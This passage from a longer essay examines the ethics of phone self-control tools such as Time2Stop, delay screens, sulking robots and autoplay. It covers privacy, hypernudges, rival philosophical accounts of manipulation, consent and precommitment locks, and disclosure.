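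In a side experiment closer to the subject of phones, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable chatbot made people's attitudes more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a chatbot can also make people think better of the apps that a self-control tool is meant to limit, though the experiment didn't measure whether people then used those apps more.

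It is less clear how much personalising a message helps. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) cites studies in which language models were more persuasive when they adapted messages to someone's personality or political ideology. On political attitudes, however, Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages had much more effect than a single generic one. The modest gap between MindShift and its simpler version fits that finding, but a comparison with 25 people is too small to settle the matter.

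### What the tool learns about weak moments

An adaptive tool needs a lot of personal data to learn when its user is likely to give in. Time2Stop tracks location, nearby Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth devices, text messages (including who the user's top contacts are), movement and light. The data go to a central server, where each person's initial model also draws on everyone else's data. Three people left the study because of privacy concerns.

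A tool could probably use such data to work out when someone gets home, whether they have company and how late they stay up. MindShift's users also report when they are stressed or bored, and the app sends a description of their situation to OpenAI, without identifying details. Wu and colleagues point to research that predicts boredom and stress from phone use, so future tools may not need to ask. One participant was already uncomfortable that the app recorded the time and her location.

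The same predictions would be valuable to a company that wants people to stay on their phones. A self-control tool could interrupt someone when a model predicts that they are bored, alone and likely to keep scrolling, and a video app could use that prediction to send them a notification.

There are ways to reduce the risk. Orzikulova and colleagues suggest training models without gathering everybody's data in one place, and Wu and colleagues suggest using open models they could run themselves. Vonschallen and colleagues propose limiting what a persuasive chatbot knows to make manipulation less likely. Zheng and Choe's app counts the characters people type but doesn't record the text. Each of these limits could make a tool less accurate, but nobody running a seven-minute-a-day tool has shown that the extra data is worth collecting.

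### Is a hypernudge a different kind of thing?

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for influence that companies continuously adjust to each person using large amounts of data. Yeung argued that it is far more powerful than an ordinary nudge, and her argument supports treating the two as different in kind. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level shows everybody the same arrangement, so customers can notice it, complain about it or get used to it. A hypernudge rearranges the options for each person, based on their past responses and patterns in other people's behaviour. The system's operator then collects their new responses and may use them for other purposes. Someone who has learned to ignore a hypernudge may find it changed the next day. Yeung also doubted that privacy notices and consent were adequate safeguards.

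Time2Stop fits this description closely. It leaves every option open, since anyone can get past it by typing 12 digits, but it retrains every night on people's responses. One could reply that the purpose of the personalisation is what matters. Time2Stop learns from people's own judgement of whether they should be using an app, while a video platform may learn from whatever keeps them watching. A fixed rule would interrupt someone working late just as often as someone scrolling. Time2Stop's models interrupted people less often than random timing did, and at moments they were more likely to agree with. On this view, personalisation can respect people's choices better than a fixed nudge. Time2Stop's explanations also make its influence less hidden, which matters to those who think manipulation has to be hidden.

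The weak point in this reply is that the tool may shape the judgement it learns from, as the effect of the explanations suggests. Orzikulova and colleagues acknowledge that people, especially younger ones, may be more willing to accept an intervention because it is personalised. They also discuss training the model on whether people leave the app, which would spare users the question. But the model would then learn which interruptions get people to leave, including ones that work only because the person is tired or annoyed. The window on the screen could look the same, so users could not easily tell that it no longer depended on what they said they wanted.

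So far there is little sign that these research tools have the power that worried Yeung. Time2Stop's updating model reduced app visits by only about three percentage points more than random timing did. Large platforms may still have that power, because they have far more data and can keep adjusting for years.

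## What separates a nudge from manipulation?

Yeung's worry was about hypernudges, but some critics think that ordinary nudges already manipulate people. Manipulation is influence that is neither honest reason-giving nor coercion and that wrongs the person influenced, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so. They would also disagree about some of these ways of steering phone use:

- A woman installs an app that makes her wait ten seconds before Instagram opens and then offers her a button for backing out.
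- A student works beside a desk robot that, like Palmo, collapses when he lifts his phone.
- An employer's software slows down social media apps on the office network, and the staff don't know about it.
- A video app starts the next video by itself unless the viewer finds the setting and turns it off.

### What counts as a nudge

In their book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and keeps everything else on the menu. The definition doesn't require a good purpose, which is presumably why Thaler signs copies of the book "nudge for good", and autoplay seems to fit it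 as well as the cafeteria does.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch tightened the definition in 2010, adding that a nudge must not appreciably increase the time, trouble or social disapproval involved in choosing the alternatives. That probably excludes the employer's software, because a slow app takes up more of the staff's time. The robot is a doubtful case because Siipi (2024), in *Danger of Slippery Slopes in Nudge Research*, reads the condition as also excluding substantial psychological sanctions, and guilt might be one.

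Hausman and Welch also wrote that nudges "work by making use of" flaws in people's decision-making. Some tools respond to a flaw without using it. One of their examples, which Collins mentions in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, is a cooling-off period. It gives buyers time to change their minds but doesn't push them either way. The delay screen is a ten-second cooling-off period, although its button for backing out steers people toward that choice.

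Neither definition specifies how easily a person must be able to resist, a gap that Saghai (2013) tries to fill in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. On this account, a nudge works mainly by triggering "shallow cognitive processes", which are fast, take little effort and involve incomplete deliberation or none. It leaves the person's options intact, and she could resist it without effort if she wanted to. She must be able to notice the influence and check her impulse to follow it, and nothing in the situation may seriously weaken those abilities. Fatigue, stress, distraction and time pressure can all do so. If an influence leaves every option open but is hard to resist, Saghai calls it a "behavioural prod".

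Autoplay may be a prod. An alert person can easily stop a video at noon, but at midnight the next one may start when the viewer is tired and already inclined to keep watching. Saghai argues that influences that reinforce our impulses, such as our taste for fatty and sugary food, are more likely to control us than influences that redirect them. But for a tool aimed at many people, the test is whether the average person could easily resist. To apply that test to autoplay, we would need to know how many viewers who want to stop actually do.

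*Shifting the concept of nudge*, a reply to Saghai, objects that this definition covers only influences that counter a person's preferences. It would then exclude influences that help people do what they already want, which are what Thaler and Sunstein had in mind. The objection seems too strong. Saghai's condition concerns what a person could do if she didn't want to go along, and the woman with the delay screen can meet it even on an evening when she is glad of the screen. Saghai also allows that people can nudge themselves.

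### The argument that nudges manipulate

A common argument against nudges runs like this:

1. Nudges work through mental processes other than deliberation.
2. Influence that bypasses deliberation disrespects people's autonomy.
3. Therefore, nudges manipulate people.

Hansen and Jespersen (2013) point out in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that some nudges get people to think. The image of a fly inside a urinal makes a man pay attention to his aim. A form that makes people answer "yes", "no" or "undecided" about organ donation before they can get a driving licence prompts a decision that many would otherwise put off. Saghai describes a campaign in Montana that truthfully told students that 81% of them had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Students who drank less as a result had used a mental shortcut, but they had also learned something relevant.

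It is hard to tell from a phone tool's design whether people deliberate. The delay screen seems meant to make people think, but in Grüning and colleagues' experiment the easy exit had more effect than the message asking people to reflect. This objection also only narrows the critics' argument, which they can limit to the many nudges that do bypass deliberation. Hausman (2022) says in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that such nudges rely on the same mechanisms that cause the flaws they are meant to correct.

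One of several objections to the claim about autonomy is that influence is unavoidable. Thaler and Sunstein argue that a cafeteria manager, for example, has to put something at eye level. But it doesn't follow that any deliberate influence is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) imagines a man on a packed underground train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He uses this as cover for a shove he could have avoided, pushing a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, somebody has to decide whether autoplay on a phone starts on or off, but nobody has to slow down the office network.

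Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys offer a better objection. They distinguish autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals, from what they call autocracy, the ability to achieve them. The woman who installed the delay screen has set her own goal, to use Instagram less, but can't act on it when she is bored. A pause that helps her do so doesn't change her goal, even if it works without her thinking about it. It may not bypass any deliberation either. Some of Heitmayer's participants couldn't remember picking up their phones, so a tool that interrupted them would have interfered with a reflex.

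This defence depends on knowing what a person's goals are. If she installed the tool herself, that is fairly good evidence of them. The employer has no such evidence about the staff, some of whom may be happy to look at Instagram between tasks. A tool can also help people reach their goals without making them better at reaching them alone, as when One Sec users slipped back during breaks from the app.

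Sarah Buss goes further and denies that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. In her view, manipulated people still make their own choices, and an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation, since people could hardly court each other without it. Her opponents reply that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve their chosen goals. In Engelen and Nys's terms, that would be a loss of autocracy, which matters even to people who still make their own choices.

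Even if nudges always bypassed deliberation and this always disrespected autonomy, it wouldn't follow that nudges are manipulative, because coercion also disrespects autonomy and isn't manipulation. The argument also needs the claim that bypassing deliberation makes an influence manipulative, which looks doubtful. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets work largely through disgust, and people dress up for job interviews to make an impression that proves little about them. Few would call either manipulative. To decide whether nudges manipulate, we need an account of which non-rational influences are manipulative.

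### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers who still define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason have trouble saying what "bypass" means. If the influence must work without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and peer pressure don't qualify, and probably none of the four phone cases does either. But if any non-rational influence counts, so does dressing up for an interview. Even this broad definition oddly leaves out the secretly slowed apps, because an employee who gives up on Instagram when it takes too long to load is reasoning well about a slow app.

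Massimo Renzo's version deals better with this case. He argues that manipulators deliberately interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, exploiting their ability to reason instead of going around it. This includes getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The employee may well have good reason to get back to work, but she does so because an app won't load, as her employer intended. It is hard to decide which reasons count, though, since a person's own reasons may differ from those an outsider thinks she has.

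On another group of accounts, manipulation is a kind of trickery. In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The slowed apps plainly count as manipulation on this account if the staff wrongly blame Instagram or the Wi-Fi. The robot also counts if the student feels guilty for hurting it, because nothing is hurt. If he enjoys the collapse as theatre, he has made no mistake, and the case for calling it manipulation is much weaker. Autoplay doesn't obviously cause any false belief or unsuitable emotion.

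Trickery can't explain why nagging or sulking is manipulative, since the target may understand exactly what is going on. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation can also consist of pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could still refuse, but it would be awkward. The robot resembles this doctor. The slow apps also penalize people for defying the employer's wishes, but the delay screen imposes a small penalty too, so pressure alone can't be enough. Joel Rudinow suggests that pressure is manipulative only if it is aimed at a weakness that the manipulator thinks will make the target unable to resist. Autoplay doesn't penalize stopping, so it isn't manipulation on this account.

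Noggle has since tried to explain trickery and pressure together. Under his Mistake Account, published in 2025, manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, such as adopting a faulty belief or emotion, or acting against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Autoplay would then manipulate people whenever it works by keeping them watching after they have decided they ought to stop, which is close to the definition of overuse. But manipulative pressure may not always work through akrasia. A parent who gives in to a nagging child, for example, may have sensibly decided that an hour's peace is worth it.

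### Must manipulation be hidden?

The account of manipulation most often applied to digital technology treats secrecy as essential. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They call an influence covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand their decision. They contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which are both open, and say that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played".

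On this view, some nudges manipulate and others don't. A nutrition label doesn't, because it is visible and helps people decide. The cafeteria layout plausibly does, because it uses a bias and is meant to work outside customers' awareness. The employer's software looks like the clearest case of manipulation among the four, though it is debatable whether impatience with a loading screen is the kind of weakness Susser and colleagues have in mind. The delay screen and autoplay are both visible. Whether the robot manipulates its owner depends on whether the owner sees through the collapse.

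Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be secret. In one example, Janice plans a trip to New York. Her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, repeatedly tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She knows why he is saying it, but she feels terrible and cancels. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's ploy would stop being manipulation once the customer saw through it, so victims would partly determine whether manipulation had happened. Klenk also suspects that governments would find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

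Susser and colleagues partly answer this. They say that a person who openly tempts or guilts others has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy, and is manipulative without having manipulated anyone. That answer fits the salesman but not Janice's father, who hides nothing and gets exactly what he wants. The collapsing robot could make a student feel guilty just as openly, as the FocusBuddy cat did with some of its users.

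Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. What matters is why the influencer chose the method, so the target's awareness is irrelevant. Klenk applies this to the meditation app Headspace, which sends users "Mindful Moments" messages. If its designers chose the messages because they show people reasons to be mindful, they aren't manipulating anyone. If they would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app, they are. (Klenk's paper states the answer to this test the wrong way round at one point, but the definition leaves no doubt about what it should be.)

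By this test, the employer manipulates the staff. A video company also manipulates its viewers if it turns on autoplay to increase viewing time without caring whether they have a reason to watch another video. The makers of a delay screen don't manipulate people if they chose the wait to let them reconsider. The robot is harder to judge. Its collapse might remind the student that he wants to finish his homework, but a designer who chose the collapse because it looked like an injury would probably have used it whether or not it reminded the student of anything.

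The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling is careless in this sense, as are many things parents do with small children. This doesn't undermine the theory, because Klenk doesn't regard manipulation as wrong by definition. But it means that calling autoplay manipulative is little guide to whether anyone should object to it.

### Transparent and non-transparent nudges

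Hansen and Jespersen also care about openness, but they judge it practically, by whether a person could reasonably be expected to work out a nudge's aim and method from the nudge itself. They combine this test with the distinction between nudges that engage reflective thinking and nudges that only affect automatic behaviour. Since automatic behaviour isn't really choice, they object to Hausman and Welch's description of nudges as ways of influencing choice.

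| | People can work out the aim and method | People can't |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflective thinking | The fly in the urinal; "look right" painted on London streets; calorie counts on menus | A doctor's choice of words to make one treatment sound safer |
| Affects automatic behaviour | Calm music while passengers board a plane; a printer set to print on both sides | Smaller cafeteria plates; a change that makes everyone an organ donor unless they opt out |

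They call the nudges in the right-hand column manipulation. The plate example comes from Brian Wansink. Journals later retracted many of his papers, so the example illustrates the category but is weak evidence for the effect. The two defaults show how the grid works. Someone who expected single-sided pages will notice the printer's setting at once, whereas most people never think about the organ donor register.

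Autoplay is more like the printer, because viewers can see the next video start and guess why, so Hansen and Jespersen would not call it manipulation. They still don't consider such nudges harmless, because people can rarely avoid the initial effect of something that acts on automatic behaviour. They hold whoever designed the nudge fully responsible for it. The delay screen is a transparent nudge that prompts reflection, and the robot is probably transparent to an adult who bought it. The employer's software would count as non-transparent, if it is a nudge at all.

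The philosopher Luc Bovens claims that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, requiring transparency would make most of them useless. Hansen and Jespersen reply that the image of a fly in a urinal works precisely because people notice it. Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot also suggests that influence doesn't always need to be hidden. Bovens could still be right about nudges towards things people don't want.

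Hidden government nudges may also lack legitimacy, Michaelsen (2024) notes in *Transparency and nudging*, because citizens in a democracy expect to be able to examine what their government does and why. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, argues that governments can address concerns about their power over citizens by keeping their nudging transparent and under democratic control. The employer's software meets neither condition, because the staff don't know about it and have no say in it.

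### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the four cases, using the broad version of bypassing reason and Noggle's 1996 version of trickery.

| Account: manipulation is... | Delay screen | Collapsing robot | Secretly slowed apps | Autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-rational influence | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle) | No | Yes, if the student thinks he has hurt it | Yes, if the staff blame the app or the network | Probably not |
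| Pressure | Barely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden exploitation of weaknesses (Susser and colleagues) | No | Only if the student doesn't see through it | Yes | No |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | No, if the wait is there to let users reconsider | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the aim is viewing time |
| A nudge people can't see through (Hansen and Jespersen) | No | Depends on the owner | Yes | No |

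Under nearly every account, the slowed apps are manipulative and the delay screen is not. The disagreement is mostly about the robot and autoplay, because scholars differ on what makes an influence wrong. Susser and colleagues focus on what the target can see, Noggle on the state of mind the target ends up in, and Klenk on why the influencer chose the method. Autoplay is visible and creates no obvious illusion, so it seems manipulative mainly to people who care about why the company switched it on. The robot is equally visible, but it produces a feeling that may be misplaced.

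Claudia Mills's definition of manipulation offers one way to resist the consensus about the slowed apps. She prefers to reserve the word for interference with people's beliefs, desires and other inner states, and to leave out changes to their circumstances. The employer did change the circumstances, because the apps really are slow. But it also left the staff with a false belief about why, and this seems to be most of what is objectionable. If it announced that social media would load slowly during working hours, people might resent the policy, but they could hardly say that anyone had tricked them.

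People also dispute whether manipulation requires intent. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, describe a general assumption that manipulators must act intentionally. This fits the robot and the employer's software, which somebody deliberately set up. But a platform may let an algorithm test thousands of variations of its screen and keep whichever ones hold people's attention longest, so no human need have chosen a version that exploits tired viewers. Klenk's account treats this as manipulation, because a company that tells an algorithm to maximise viewing time and never checks how it does so is careless in the relevant way. This answer is more convincing than denying that the platform manipulates people or saying that it does so only in a looser sense.

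Some philosophers doubt that a single definition of manipulation is possible. Felicia Ackerman thinks the word is associated with deceptiveness, pressure, playing on irrational impulses and several other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. This seems the most useful approach to phone tools. One can object to the robot's use of guilt, the employer's secrecy and the timing of autoplay without first deciding whether all three are manipulation.

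### Is it still wrong if it helps?

Most self-control tools are meant to help their users, but few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it harms people. A robot that manipulated a student into finishing his homework could therefore wrong him even if he benefited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for people who debate whether paternalistic nudges are manipulative, showing that the nudges are beneficial doesn't settle the question.

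Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal still isn't treating you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it, even if they want you to be happy. On that view, a robot that made a student feel guilty for his own good would be taking over a decision that belonged to him.

Manipulation that helps someone may still be justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend stops her with a manipulative trick. Most people would probably forgive him, but they might also think another way would have been better. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. Susser and colleagues similarly think that the cafeteria is plausibly manipulative but that its benefits might justify it.

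If this is right, a defender of the robot has to show that it does enough good and that no gentler method would work as well. Both are hard to show at present. Nobody has shown that a robot like Palmo cuts phone use, and the stakes are much lower than for someone escaping abuse. Ouf and Hussein's planned comparison of their moody cat with a neutral reminder would at least test whether a gentler method works as well.

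Others would say that the robot may not need justifying. Marcia Baron holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, but that it doesn't apply in some settings. Nobody wrongs a theatre audience by making it cry, or a football defender by faking a pass. A student who bought the robot and enjoys its sulking may be in a similar position, although buying it may not amount to the right sort of consent. Shlomo Cohen (2025) goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use small non-rational influences to put each other at ease.

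Thaler and Sunstein answer the charge of paternalism by saying that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", meaning by the choices they would make with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Hausman doubts that preferences "purified" in this way are a good standard of what is good for someone. Nobody can observe these preferences, so the designer has to guess, and may well guess that the user wants what the designer wants. A designer who assumed that anyone with perfect self-control would put the phone away at bedtime would be wrong about the man with insomnia in Zheng and Choe's study, who had already thought through whether to do so.

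## When does the user's consent make the influence acceptable?

Designers can ask people what they want instead of guessing. Asking also seems to answer much of the worry about manipulation, since someone who buys a robot because it sulks has little reason to object when it does. But people often agree to only part of what a tool does, and they may not want at bedtime what they agreed to at noon. Sometimes a parent or manager agrees to a tool that someone else has to use.

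### Four things to agree to

In *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, Jacobs (2019) distinguishes four things a user can agree to. For each, the table gives a question that the makers of a phone robot might ask a buyer.

| Consent to... | Question | Why someone might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Do you want to spend less time on Instagram? | They only want fewer interruptions |
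| The method | May the robot act hurt when you pick up your phone? | They don't want to feel guilty |
| The occasions | May it do this up to five times an evening? | They expect calls from work until eight |
| The data | May we store a record of when you use your phone? | They don't want a log of their nights |

Some users accept an app's goal but not its method. Some FocusBuddy users wanted to keep the reminders but switch off the cat's moods. Three people left the Time2Stop study over privacy, though they presumably still wanted to use their phones less.

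A single "I agree" button hides these differences. Jacobs proposes short screens instead, based on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that people need a small amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. In one example, an app for people who want to drink less explains its target, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "more info". The user then answers similar questions about logging drinks, receiving up to five messages a day and letting the company store the data.

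Jacobs acknowledges that people rarely read terms and conditions and expects this to be hard to fix. Short consent screens would probably help, but they suit some tools better than others. Most people understand what five messages a day means. Explaining what a Time2Stop user is agreeing to is much harder, because the model retrains every night and nobody can say in advance when the app will intervene.

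People also can't agree to effects that nobody foresaw. Jacobs imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who gets a pill bottle that flashes when her medicine is due. With her permission, the company can also send her family reports on whether she takes it. Miriam finds it hard to refuse because she depends on her relatives, and then worries that they will use the reports to move her into a nursing home. She wanted help remembering her pills but ends up feeling more powerless than before. A teenager whose parents ask her to share a weekly phone report is in a similar position.

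Jacobs argues that being able to delete an app does not remove these concerns, because some people come to depend on a tool and others face pressure to keep it. Someone recovering from burnout may fear that deleting an app meant to ease them back into work will make their return harder. An employee who stops using a tool that the employer paid for may have to repay the cost. A systematic review, *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, describes consent, privacy and manipulation as under-explored.

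### The lock at ten at night

A rule that consent must be easy to withdraw is awkward for tools that help because they are hard to get out of. Suppose a woman locks Instagram at noon until the next morning because she expects to want it later, and at ten that night she wants it back. Keeping it locked overrides what she wants now, but unlocking it overrides the choice she made at noon.

The best-known case of precommitment is Odysseus, who had his men tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering the ship onto the rocks, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, also mention the economist Thomas Schelling's example of pregnant women who expect to want pain relief during labour and ask the hospital staff in advance not to have nitrous oxide in the delivery room.

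There is a good case for following the earlier wish. At noon, the woman can think about the evenings she regretted staying up, while at ten she is tired and a company has worked hard to make her want its app. Botes (2022) points out in *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior* that some algorithms target people's vulnerabilities instead of letting them decide when they are calm and clear-headed. The wish at ten may therefore be less her own than it feels. Lasting plans are also arguably closer to who a person is than passing desires.

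One reason to favour the woman's later wish is that she knows things at ten that she didn't know at noon. Her sister may have just posted pictures of a new baby. Schelling's example is uncomfortable for the same reason. A woman in labour knows how much it hurts, and it isn't obvious why her earlier guess should count for more. Long-term plans aren't always wiser. Reijula and Hertwig point to misers and people with anorexia, whose self-control doesn't make their lives better. They also describe George Ainslie's view that neither short-term nor long-term desires are the true self, but that a person's desires bargain with one another and arrive at rules such as "never drink beer before 6 p.m." Botes thinks that because people's beliefs and circumstances change, respecting their autonomy means respecting them over time and not just when they first agree.

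Odysseus is an easy case because he was wrong to want to be untied while the Sirens sang, and his crew, with wax in their ears, could see that. A woman who sets an evening limit on Instagram at noon judges her usual evenings better than she will at ten. But by ten she knows more about that particular evening, and no app can reliably tell whether it is an exception.

This is the best argument for a lock that she can always open, but only after a delay. Suppose it opens twenty minutes after she asks. If she was only bored, the wish may have passed by then, and if she really wants to see the baby, she has lost only twenty minutes. The lock should never block calls or anything else she might need in an emergency. The app could also let her shorten the delay, but only from the next day, so that she can't undo the arrangement on one tired evening.

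Someone who has lost control of their phone use might object that a lock with a way out won't help them, just as ropes that came loose after twenty minutes wouldn't have helped Odysseus. They could instead give the code to a friend, as Odysseus relied on his crew to decide when to untie him. A friend can recognise an emergency better than an app can, but may also give in.

A slow exit also somewhat resembles a subscription that takes weeks to cancel, but the woman chose the delay herself and knew how long it would be. The lock would be pointless if she could delete the app in seconds, so it is reasonable for deletion to wait until morning too. There is no such reason to delay cancelling a payment or withdrawing consent to data collection. Jacobs considers the worry that people won't persist if they can withdraw easily, and answers that voluntary use takes priority. A lock that always opens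 by morning seems compatible with voluntary use. It is also firmer than Apple's limits, which people can dismiss with a tap.

### Self-nudges and boosts

People can also steer themselves without handing control to an app. Reijula and Hertwig call this self-nudging. It requires people to see how their surroundings affect what they do and to know how to change those surroundings. They suggest keeping a phone out of sight, turning off notifications, or setting a browser to open on a good news site instead of social media. People can also appoint a friend as referee, with a penalty for failure such as wearing a rival football team's shirt for a day.

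Reijula and Hertwig think self-nudging avoids most objections to nudging. Nobody else bypasses people's reasoning, and people decide how hard the change will be to reverse. Because they restrict only their own freedom, they may even remove an option altogether, which a nudge by definition can't do.

Some researchers regard self-nudges as a kind of boost, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define as an intervention that targets people's competences instead of their immediate behaviour, such as teaching them to understand health statistics. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so people can turn it down, whereas some nudges work on people who haven't noticed them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also expect the effects of a successful boost to last after the intervention ends, and a nudged person to go back to their old behaviour.

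By that test, many phone tools are nudges even when people choose them. One Sec is an example, since its users slipped back during breaks from it. Self-nudges, such as putting the phone in a drawer, don't fit the definition of a boost neatly either. The person keeps the knowledge of how to steer themselves, but the behaviour may last only while the phone stays in the drawer.

Self-nudging takes motivation and mental effort, so the people who need it most may be the least likely to do it. Reijula and Hertwig accept this, but add that a changed default can keep working when motivation is low. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence yet and that their own examples are untested. Someone who has resisted one temptation may feel entitled to another. Living by many rules may also make life less spontaneous, and Philips warns in a 2023 master's thesis, *The use and effect of self-nudging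 to reduce social media use*, of an emotional toll on people who impose such nudges on themselves. Reijula and Hertwig agree with Schelling that more people suffer from too little self-control than from too much.

A more political objection is that self-nudging leaves individuals to defend themselves against companies with far greater resources. Reijula and Hertwig think ordinary self-control is no longer enough because commercial environments have become so good at hijacking people's impulses, not because people's self-control has got worse. This seems to support changing those environments, but they answer that policymakers rarely can, or should, reach into people's homes, whereas people can rearrange their homes themselves. That is a good reason to teach people to self-nudge, but it doesn't excuse a company for designing autoplay to keep tired people watching.

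### Rules for designers

The best-known rules for designers are the eight principles that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander published in 1999. According to them, the makers of a persuasive technology should:

- never aim at an outcome that would be unethical without the technology;
- never act from motives that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion;
- take responsibility for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted;
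- respect users' privacy at least as much as their own;
- look closely at any design that passes personal information to a third party;
- disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal;
- never misinform people in order to persuade them;
- never try to persuade people of something they wouldn't consent to be persuaded of themselves.

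Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggest that the more of these principles a design breaks, the more likely it is to be unethical. Their rule against misinforming people applies even when the cause is good. For example, they reject a scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to reduce her risk of an eating disorder, partly because people who discover the deception may stop trusting such devices altogether.

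None of the eight principles requires anyone to ask for the user's consent. The last, called the golden rule, concerns what the designers would consent to, and Jacobs objects that designers may be very different from the people they design for. A calorie counter may suit a designer with a healthy attitude to food but seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. Similarly, a designer who would enjoy being scolded by a robot learns little from that about how an anxious student would react.

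Jacobs's own conditions focus more on the user. A persuasive technology must not significantly block or burden people's options, must make people aware of the influence and its methods, and must serve goals that they share. Keymoment, a key holder described in *Technology for Behavior Change*, probably meets the first condition. If its owner takes the car key, it throws the bike key at their feet, but they can hang the bike key back up and drive. The woman's lock doesn't meet that condition, even though she asked for it. The condition seems too strict for precommitment, where the user has agreed to have an option blocked.

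Smids, in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, regards voluntariness as the most important ethical question about such tools. Force and credible threats violate it, and so does influence that people are unaware of and can't control. Judging a tool involves asking whether an outside influence controls the user and whether the user acts intentionally. The lock is hard to classify on this test too, because it controls the woman at ten but she intentionally set it up at noon.

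Andreas Spahn approaches the problem through discourse ethics, which judges influence by the standards of an honest discussion, where people give reasons and others can question them. In *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, Nickel and Spahn use it to distinguish symmetrical from asymmetrical communication, and they separate trust in a device from trust in its makers. The second distinction matters for phone tools because someone may trust a timer to keep time without trusting the company with their data.

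*Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* objects that most persuasive technology offers no reasons or arguments, so discourse ethics fits only a few of its methods. This seems true of FocuShift, whose flap gives nobody a reason to stop scrolling. But its designers can still give their reasons to people deciding whether to use it. On that view, the discussion happens when people set up a tool, so it is all the more important that they understand what they are agreeing to.

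### Does telling people spoil the effect?

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander excuse designers from disclosure when it would ruin a good purpose, so it matters how often disclosure has that effect. Much of the research on nudges doesn't test this. Reijula and Hertwig checked 14 studies in which researchers moved food around to get people to choose more fruit and vegetables. None of the researchers told participants what they had changed or why it was supposed to work.

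Reijula and Hertwig cite mixed evidence on whether disclosing a nudge weakens it. In a 2015 experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life, with some answers set as defaults. They told some people about the defaults beforehand, and others afterwards with a chance to revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices. But a review of experiments with smaller plates found that the plates had more effect when people didn't know they were in a study about food. This is only indirect evidence about disclosure, because people can know that their eating is being studied without knowing how the nudge works.

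The evidence on phones and chatbots is fairly encouraging about being open with users. People agreed with Time2Stop's interruptions more often when it explained them, and Velez and colleagues' chatbot changed far more minds when it argued openly. One Sec's users also know why the app makes them wait.

The effect of disclosure is less clear when a method depends on emotion. Suppose a student is told that a robot like Palmo collapses because its designers wanted it to look hurt. If he still puts his phone down, disclosure hasn't stopped the method from working. If the collapse no longer affects him, it worked only because he didn't understand it, so he never really agreed to the method. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's exception would then let designers keep a method secret when users most need to know about it.

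Disclosure isn't the same as consent. Reijula and Hertwig mention guidelines from the Obama administration that required officials to publish the principles behind such interventions, and doubt that everyone affected would read them.

### People who didn't choose the tool

Cesareo, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021), in *The ubiquity of social reinforcement*, tried a nudge on people who had simply gone out for a drink. In a busy pub in Milan, two observers posing as customers recorded phone use at six tables, checking each table every 35 seconds. A week later, they repeated the observations with a wooden basket on each table. Each basket could hold six phones and carried a slogan that translates as "Are you really social? #LayItDown".

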